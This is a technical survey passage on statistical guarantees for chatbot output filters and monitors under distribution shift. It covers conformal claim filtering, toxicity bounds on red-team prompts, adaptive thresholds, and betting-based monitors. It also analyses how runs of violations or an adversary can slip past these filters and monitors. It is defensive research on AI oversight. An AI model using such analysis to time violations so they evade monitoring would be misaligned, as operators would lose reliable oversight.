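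A deployed chatbot receives prompts one at a time, and their distribution may keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter to this setting. For each new prompt, it updates its estimate of the likelihood ratio, recalculates the weights and sets a new threshold for deleting claims. This requires no information about whether earlier answers were correct.

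The estimate combines several models that restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more prompts. Those that restart sooner can follow sudden changes, while the others are more stable when little is changing. The method gives more weight to models that have recently performed well.

The theorem bounds the difference between α and the average error rate over T prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

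max{(V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T} + 1/√n,

where n is the number of calibration examples and V is the total change in the prompt distribution over time. It shrinks as T and n grow only if V grows more slowly than T. If the distribution keeps changing by a similar amount with every prompt, V/T stays constant and the bound does not approach zero. The theorem also assumes that the ratios are bounded and that they fit a logistic model, which an operator can't easily check for text.

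Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of shift on medical answers (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData), with 2,000 prompts in each run. The table gives averages over five runs with a gradual shift. The target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims.

| Dataset | No false claims: uncorrected | No false claims: CoFact | Claims kept: uncorrected | Claims kept: CoFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
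| MedLFQA | 81.1% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 71.5% |
| WikiData | 88.4% | 89.6% | 78.0% | 74.8% |

The other three patterns gave similar results. On MedLFQA, the correction came close to the target but deleted many more claims. On WikiData, the shift did little harm even before the correction.

CoFact was also tested on real prompts from WildChat, with the first half of the period used for calibration and the second half for testing. The uncorrected filter stayed below 90% for most of the test. CoFact also fell short over the first 50 prompts and came close to the target after about 150. An operator relying on it would therefore have weaker protection just after the prompts change.

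### A toxicity bound for red-team prompts

Zollo and colleagues apply reweighting to a safety property. They had toxicity scores for replies to ordinary prompts and wanted a bound for red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful replies. Prompt Risk Control, their method for choosing system prompts, assumes that the two distributions match, so they extended it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on embeddings, and use it to compute an interval for each prompt's likelihood ratio.
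2. Keep each scored reply with probability w/b, where w is the midpoint of its interval and b is at least as large as any of these midpoints.
3. Compute the usual upper bound on the quantiles of toxicity from the replies that remain.
4. Raise this bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

Step 2 is rejection sampling, which discards some of the data to produce a smaller sample that resembles the new mix. Ordinary confidence bounds apply to this sample. In the two-category example with b = 6, it would keep all 50 hard prompts but only about 117 of the 949 ordinary ones. With δ = 0.05 and a 5% limit, an exact binomial test allows 3 violations among these 167 prompts (1.8%), compared with 38 among 999 (3.8%).

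Step 4 can loosen the bound even more. If the widest interval is 0.1 wide, the method subtracts 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points, from its bound on the share of replies below each toxicity level. The bound on the median then comes from about the 61st percentile of the bound in step 3.

The experiment used 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset and 38,961 unscored red-team prompts. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 1. The figures are medians for a single system prompt.

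| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound without the correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound with the correction | 0.01541 |
| Observed on red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low and the corrected one held, but a single comparison can't show whether the corrected bound holds 90% of the time, as the theorem states. The theorem also assumes that the two distributions have smooth densities, which the operator has to take on trust.

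The corrected bound is about 19 times the observed value. Most of this gap comes from the method, because the uncorrected bound was too low by only 0.00005. The corrected bound could still be useful, since it would satisfy a limit of 0.025 on median toxicity. But the median is a poor measure of safety on red-team prompts, because almost half of the replies could be extremely toxic even when the median is low. A bound on CVaR would be more relevant, and probably looser.

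Reweighting seems plausible here because the ordinary dataset also contained harmful requests to give more weight to, such as the one about sabotaging a roller coaster. The bound covers only prompts like those the red team wrote. Zollo and colleagues note that nobody can sample in advance from what real attackers will try.

### Fixed weights and a bound on the excess loss

An operator who can't estimate the ratios can choose weights by judgement. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the approach by Barber and colleagues from coverage to any bounded loss that never rises with λ. The operator fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, and the rule picks the smallest λ with

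(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B)/(Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α plus an excess. For losses between 0 and B, the excess is at most B times the weighted sum of the total variation distances that Barber and colleagues use. This bound holds for any shift, including a change in the annotation guidelines, but the operator usually doesn't know how large the excess is.

For example, suppose the share of hard prompts rose from 5% to 30% 100 prompts ago, and the other 899 calibration prompts are older. With equal weights, the bound allows an excess of up to 45 percentage points. If each weight is 1% smaller than the one after it, the older prompts have about 36% of the total weight and the bound falls to 18 points, which is still too loose to certify a 5% limit. Because these weights never add up to more than 99, the rule also can't meet a limit below 1% unless the system refuses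 every prompt.

In practice, the method did much better than the bound suggests. Farinhas and colleagues simulated a task in which a model assigns several labels to each case. They used the same decaying weights and set a limit of 0.2 on the average share of correct labels missed.

| Data | Equal weights | Decaying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two sudden changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
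| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

Their only language experiment used questions from the Natural Questions dataset and gave more weight to calibration questions similar to the new one. The average loss matched the limit of 0.30 with or without weights, but weighting made the sets of answers slightly smaller (23.0 answers on average instead of 24.6). The experiment split the data at random, so it doesn't show how well the method works under distribution shift. The weights also depended on the new question, which the main theorem doesn't allow. A modified bound covers such weights, but the amount by which it exceeds the limit is even harder to assess.

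### Guarantees for kinds of prompts

All the methods so far correct the average over prompts for one shift. An operator may also want a guarantee for each kind of prompt, so that a low violation rate on easy questions doesn't offset a high rate on evictions. A guarantee for eviction prompts is the same as a guarantee under a shift that leaves only eviction prompts.

A guarantee for every individual prompt would be ideal, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest an approximate version that gives more weight to calibration examples near a chosen point. The guarantee then holds on average over that neighbourhood.

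#### A threshold for each group

The simplest approach is to divide prompts into groups and calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. In the two-category example with a 5% limit, the ordinary group can have at most 46 violations among its 949 prompts, and the hard group at most 1 among its 50. Each group then has an expected violation rate of at most 5%, and so does any mix of the two. The operator needs to know which group each prompt belongs to, but not how the mix will change.

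Separate thresholds require a stricter filter for hard prompts. With known ratios, the operator could allow 6 hard violations alongside 9 ordinary ones, because the low violation rate on ordinary prompts made up for the hard ones. If a group has fewer than 19 calibration prompts, the system can meet a 5% limit only by refusing every prompt in that group. Separate thresholds also don't protect against changes within a group, such as eviction questions becoming more personal.

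Overlapping groups quickly leave too few calibration prompts for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt is in Spanish or mentions a court date, define 1,024 combinations, more than the 999 calibration prompts.

#### A family of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by asking for coverage under many reweightings at once. The operator chooses a family of functions f of the prompt. For every non-negative f in this family, the method ensures that

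the mean of f(x) · (miss − α) is at most 0,

where "miss" is 1 if the prediction set leaves out the true answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary marginal guarantee. If f is 1 for eviction prompts and 0 for others, it is a guarantee for eviction prompts. If f is a likelihood ratio, it is a guarantee under that shift. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that weighted conformal prediction for a known shift corresponds to the smallest such family, which contains only multiples of one ratio.

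To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with a function g(x) from the same family, fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression. With α = 0.05, each score above g adds 0.95 times its distance from g to the loss, and each score below adds 0.05 times its distance, which puts g near the 95th percentile. Once g minimizes the total loss, a small change to it in the direction of any f in the family can't reduce the loss. Apart from ties, this means the scores above g have 5% of the total weight under every such f. The fit also includes the new example, with each possible value of its unknown score in turn, so exchangeability extends the result to that example.

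When groups overlap, g could be a base value plus one adjustment for Spanish and another for evictions. Ten features then need 11 parameters instead of 1,024 separate thresholds. The guarantee holds for Spanish prompts overall and for eviction prompts overall, but not for Spanish prompts about evictions unless the operator adds that combination to the family.

The family can be rich enough to approximate every covariate shift, but the method then estimates the coverage it achieves instead of guaranteeing the exact target level. Richer families also tend to need larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* reports that sets from this method were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, and notes that the operator usually doesn't know which family contains the real shift.

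Small groups remain difficult. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups and shifts that depend on the true answer as well as the prompt. Its bound on a group's coverage error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 10% of 999 examples, with α = δ = 0.05, one term of the bound alone is 89 percentage points. This is a worst-case figure that covers complicated families of groups and shifts. If the group had its own threshold, based on 100 prompts, its true violation rate would typically vary by only about 2 percentage points between calibration sets.

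#### Claim filters with group guarantees

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, apply this approach to Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter, whose reliability can vary with the topic. Their version chooses a threshold for each prompt so that the guarantee holds for every group in the family. It can also guarantee lower reliability for a prompt when the usual level would require deleting too much of the answer. The original filter deletes many true claims because its confidence scores are imperfect, so they also train the scoring function to keep more claims after calibration.

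*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) returns to calibrating each group separately. Its guarantee holds for any confidence score, as long as the examples are exchangeable. A better score increases the number of claims that remain but does not change the guarantee.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method by Cherian and colleagues on shifting prompts, again with a target of 90%. Under the gradual shift on MedLFQA, 94.0% of its answers contained no false claims, but it kept only 38.9% of claims. On WikiData's biographies it kept 91.0% of claims, but only 72.4% of answers contained no false claims, compared with 88.4% for the uncorrected filter. It also stayed below the target for most of the WildChat test. It may have missed the target because the shifts lay outside the family of reweightings that its guarantee covers. A family based on topics, for example,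 would not cover a shift towards more obscure people within one topic.

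## Detecting shift and adjusting the threshold after deployment

Reweighting relies only on the new prompts, even when CoFact updates the weights with each one, so it can't correct for a chatbot that has started to handle the same prompts worse. An operator who also monitors the model's uncertainty, or learns which replies broke the rule, can respond to more kinds of change.

### Screening single prompts

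Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, test each new prompt before the system answers it. They measure how uncertain the model is by predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. The prompt's conformal p-value is

(1 + number of calibration prompts with at least as much uncertainty)/(n + 1).

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration prompts are at least as uncertain as the new one. The p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so a test at the 5% level flags the prompt. The system declines to answer flagged prompts and builds ordinary conformal prediction sets for the rest. Even without a shift, it declines about 5% of prompts by mistake.

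A second version counts only the calibration prompts whose prediction sets, calibrated on the other prompts, contain the correct answer. Its p-value is never larger than the first version's, so it flags a larger share of ordinary prompts than the stated level. If the sets miss the correct answer for half of the most uncertain calibration prompts, a 5% test flags about 10% of ordinary prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With a 28% error limit and calibration on psychology questions, the prediction sets missed the correct answer for up to 83% of mathematics questions. Screening reduced this to 15%. If both figures come from the same prediction sets, the system must have declined at least four fifths of the mathematics questions, because only 17% of the sets contained the correct answer before screening and 85% did afterwards.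 Screening made much less difference within a single subject. For Qwen2 7B on health questions with a 10% limit, the average error rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4%.

The test can't detect confident mistakes. If customers start asking about a law that changed after the model's training, the model may give the same outdated answer every time, and the prompt will pass because the entropy is low. Prompts that pass may therefore not be exchangeable with the calibration set, so the conformal guarantee may not hold for them.

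Some changes are visible only across many prompts. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose from a list of options. It compares how often the model chooses each option in each window of 50 prompts with the usual frequencies. This comparison detected 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each option was correct, while detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed them. After an alarm, the system switches to a more cautious threshold.

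Thresholds certified by Learn Then Test were set to limit errors among answered prompts to 10%. Across 27 tests under shift, the error rate exceeded this limit in 3 to 5 tests with a learned uncertainty score and in 5 to 15 with the highest option probability as the score. Choosing thresholds by how far a prompt had drifted made little difference. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen.

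### Adaptive conformal inference

If the operator learns the outcome of each reply, it can adjust the filter without first identifying what changed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, does this by adjusting the error level used to compute the conformal threshold. The next prediction set grows after a miss and shrinks slightly after a success.

The same idea can adjust the setting λ of the legal-advice filter directly:

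next λ = λ + γ · (loss − α).

The filter sends a draft if its score is below 1 − λ. A violation raises λ by γ(1 − α), and any other outcome, including a refusal, lowers it by γα. The step size γ controls how fast the filter reacts. The table traces ten prompts with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, so λ rises by 0.08 or falls by 0.02.

| Prompt | λ | Sends scores below | Draft's score | Result | Loss | Next λ |
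|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Sent, acceptable | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 | Sent, acceptable | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Sent, violation | 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.35 | Sent, violation | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Sent, violation | 1 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Refused | 0 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Refused | 0 | 0.66 |
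| 8 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.20 | Sent, acceptable | 0 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 | Refused | 0 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Sent, acceptable | 0 | 0.60 |

#### The long-run average

Adding up the changes in λ over T prompts cancels all the intermediate values, which mathematicians call telescoping. What remains is

average loss = α + (final λ − first λ)/(γT).

In the table, this is 0.2 + 0.10/(0.1 × 10) = 0.3, which matches the three violations in ten prompts.

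Once λ reaches 1, the system refuses every draft, so the loss is 0 and λ falls again. Therefore λ can never exceed 1 + γ, and the average loss exceeds α by at most (1 + γ − first λ)/(γT). This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the bound holds for any sequence of prompts, even one that an attacker chooses. It also holds when the scoring model is useless, because the rule then meets the limit by refusing often.

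The operator can safely stop λ from falling below 0, since this only makes the filter stricter, but capping λ at 1 is unsafe. Suppose the scoring model gives drafts that break the rule a score of 0. At λ = 1 the system refuses one of these drafts, and λ drops just below 1. The system then sends the next one, and λ returns to the cap. The cycle repeats, so half of all outputs break the rule, whatever α is. Without the cap, λ would rise above 1 after each violation, and the system would refuse many more drafts before sending another.

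#### Long runs of violations

The average violation rate can be low even when violations come in long runs. For example, 1,900 acceptable replies followed by 100 violations give a rate of exactly 5%. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each violation raises λ by only 0.0095. If the scoring model gives very low scores to a new kind of violation, the filter can send 53 in a row before λ rises from 0.5 to 1. If 1,000 acceptable replies come first, they lower λ from 0.5 to 0, and the filter can then send 106 violations in a row.

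A larger step size shortens these runs. With γ = 0.1, the longest run from λ = 0 is 11 violations, but each violation moves λ by almost a tenth of its range, so the filter swings between lenient and strict.

The rule also limits violations as a share of all prompts, not of replies sent. In the table, three of the seven replies sent (43%) were violations.

### Late and missing feedback

The original method needs the correct answer to every prompt to check whether the prediction set contained it. The filter needs less feedback because a refusal has a loss of 0, so the operator only has to judge the replies that customers saw. But the rule as described still requires the operator to judge each of those replies before the next prompt arrives.

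Verdicts on toxicity or legal advice usually take longer. If a chatbot answers 1,000 prompts a day and annotators need a week, it sends up to 7,000 replies before the first correction to the threshold.

Because people can label only a small share of replies, the operator can pick 2% at random and count each violation found as 50, which gives the correct total number of violations on average. But with γ = 0.01, a single violation then raises λ by about 0.5. Dividing γ by 50 reduces that increase to about 0.01, but the average violation rate then takes 50 times as many prompts to get equally close to the limit.

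Random selection matters because voluntary ratings can be misleading. A user who asked for dangerous instructions and received them may well give the reply a thumbs up. A scoring model can judge replies immediately, but the rule then limits the rate of replies the model flags rather than the rate of actual violations.

### Learning from ratings of the answers shown

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, aim to limit errors among answered prompts when the system learns only whether the answers it showed were correct. Their method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible confidence thresholds. For each prompt, it works as follows:

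1. Pick a threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Answer if the model's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.
3. Assign a loss of 0 to a correct answer, nearly 1 to a wrong one and about α to an abstention.
4. Apply this loss to every threshold that would have led to the same action, and reduce the weights of thresholds with higher losses.

Under these losses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below about α. The fourth step makes learning much faster. If the confidence is 0.7 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer, so one rating applies to all of them. The method divides each loss by roughly the probability of the action to correct for actions it rarely takes. Because it picks thresholds at random, it sometimes answers prompts that it would not answer under its best threshold,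 and so keeps learning about them.

The theorem holds for any sequence of questions, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. Its bound on the excess error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, unless the system abstains on nearly everything. The bound is loose in practice. With 30,000 questions, a 10% error limit and half the questions answered, it allows an error rate of about 24% at 95% confidence.

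In the main test of shift, GPT-5.4 answered questions from TriviaQA and then from the harder Natural Questions dataset. After the switch, errors rose sharply with a standard version that lacked the fourth step, while ExAUL kept them under control. Lee and colleagues also varied the share of harder questions in streams of 60,000. The table shows the error rate among answered questions, with a limit of 10%.

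| Order of questions | Model | 20% harder | 40% harder | 60% harder | 80% harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed throughout | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Harder ones last | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Harder ones last | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The method's overall error rate exceeded the limit in most cases where harder questions were the majority. The error rate on harder questions stayed at about 16% to 21% whatever their share, so the overall rate met the limit only when the lower error rate on easier questions offset it.

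In a simulated conversation about text passages, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. Against a simulated user who tried to cause errors, ExAUL stayed within a 20% limit, partly by abstaining often.

These tests were favourable in that every answer received immediate feedback. In the question-answering tests, the feedback came from GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. Real users rate few answers, and their ratings are less reliable when they don't know the correct answer.

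### Monitors that an operator can check at any time

An operator may prefer to leave the filter unchanged until there is good evidence that it has become unsafe. Repeating an ordinary significance test is a poor way to detect this, because independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

A betting process like the one Kotte used for calibration avoids this problem. The gambler again starts with one unit of money, but now bets that replies will break the rule more often than the limit allows. After each reply, the process multiplies the gambler's money by

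1 + κ · (loss − α),

where κ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome. With α = 0.05 and κ = 1, a violation multiplies the money by 1.95 and an acceptable reply multiplies it by 0.95. At a violation rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair.

The operator can check after every reply and raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 units. Ville's inequality, the result behind the calibration test, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. If the true rate is 10%, the alarm takes about 145 replies to go off. Refusals leave the money unchanged, so the operator needs verdicts only on the replies sent.

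The gambler loses money while the system is safe, which delays later alarms. After 1,000 replies at a 5% violation rate, the typical balance is about 0.0000002 units. If the rate then rises to 10%, the alarm takes roughly 890 replies, compared with 145 for a gambler starting with one unit. To reduce this delay, an operator can start new betting processes at intervals and divide the false-alarm probability among them.

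A monitor can also decide which outputs to release. Kotte computes, for each threshold, an upper bound on the average risk of all outputs so far that would have passed it. The system releases an output only if it passes a threshold whose bound is at or below α. For n such outputs, the bound is their mean loss plus

√[(n/4 + ρ) · (2 ln(1/δ) + ln((n/4 + ρ)/ρ))]/n,

with ρ set to 25 in the experiments. It holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the risk changes arbitrarily. Kotte lists Conformal Selective Acting, a 2026 method by Khosravi and Huo, among closely related methods that control the risk of selected outputs at any time.

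With a single threshold, δ = 0.1 and a 10% limit, the bound requires 212 error-free outcomes before the monitor can release its first output. One of Kotte's tests matches this exactly: of 600 error-free JSON outputs, the monitor released 388, the number left after the first 212. The monitor also needs verdicts on the outputs it withholds, which is possible when a program can check them but expensive when people have to.

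The bound covers the average since the start, so it also reacts slowly to a sudden change. After 1,000 outcomes without an error, about 60 bad outputs in a row could pass before the bound exceeded 10%.

### Kotte's transfer tests

Kotte compared a fixed threshold, an adaptive rule and this monitor on 16 combinations of a model and a change of dataset. Calibration used one dataset and testing used another, such as news articles followed by social media posts. The models listed the names in a text or answered questions. The highest error rate allowed among released outputs was 10%.

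At each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, the adaptive rule exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 cases, the same number as the fixed threshold. The monitor never exceeded the limit, because it released essentially nothing.

#### The sign of the update

The adaptive result looks like strong evidence against adaptive conformal inference, but the printed update runs in the wrong direction. The system releases an output if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and the update is

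next threshold = threshold + γ · (α − loss).

A wrong answer therefore lowers the threshold, which releases more outputs, and the text describes the same behaviour. The appendix doesn't resolve the problem, because it repeats the sign in a theorem and describes this as the implemented update. The theorem is only the telescoping identity, which holds for either sign as long as the threshold stays within its allowed range. With the printed sign, errors tend to push the threshold to the bottom of that range.

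The results suggest that the code used the sign printed in the paper. On the transfer from news to social media, with γ = 0.01 and 1,287 examples, Qwen2.5-3B withheld only 1% of its outputs and had an error rate of 53% on the rest. A rule that became stricter after errors would have kept the average loss over all examples below about 18%, unless even its strictest threshold released nearly everything. On the same transfer, the 72-billion-parameter model withheld essentially all its outputs. A correct rule would have lowered the threshold by 0.001 after each refusal, enough to take it from 1 to 0 within the 1,287 examples.

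The effect of the step size γ supports the same conclusion. As γ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the average share of withheld outputs fell from 59% to 26%. Error rates were far above the limit, so a correct rule should have withheld more outputs as a larger γ made it react faster.

An earlier version of the paper printed the opposite sign and reported violations in only 3 of 14 transfers. In ten of the 14, the error rate among released outputs was zero, probably because the system released almost nothing. That version differs in other ways, so it doesn't establish how well a correct rule would do. Kotte also reports that adaptation reduced violations under gradual shift from 60% of configurations to 4%. Both versions give these figures, so they may come from the earlier rule.

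#### What remains of the negative result

The failures of the fixed threshold don't depend on the update, so they are still good evidence that a certificate from one dataset may not hold on another. The adaptive rule becomes more lenient after errors, so its failures are almost no evidence about the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed.

A correct version might still have missed Kotte's target, because it limits the error rate over all prompts, not among answered ones. The operator could instead control the error rate among answered prompts by updating the threshold only after the system answers. But once the threshold is above every confidence score, the system answers nothing and so receives no feedback that would lower the threshold.

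The monitor's record is also less impressive than it seems. Kotte attributes its failure to release any answers to the minimum abstention rate, which was between 33% and 83% in these tests. Those rates would have allowed some answers in every case, so weak confidence scores or a conservative bound must explain the remaining abstentions. At a limit of 40%, however, the monitor released 56% of one model's outputs on the transfer to social media without exceeding the limit.

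Kotte also argues that adaptive rules fail because they receive feedback only on released outputs. In the proof, an opponent makes the first released output wrong, so the error rate among released outputs is immediately 100%. But the same opponent can defeat the monitor with full feedback, by waiting until the monitor has recorded 212 correct outputs and then making the first released output wrong. The monitor's guarantee still holds only because it averages over withheld outputs as well as released ones.
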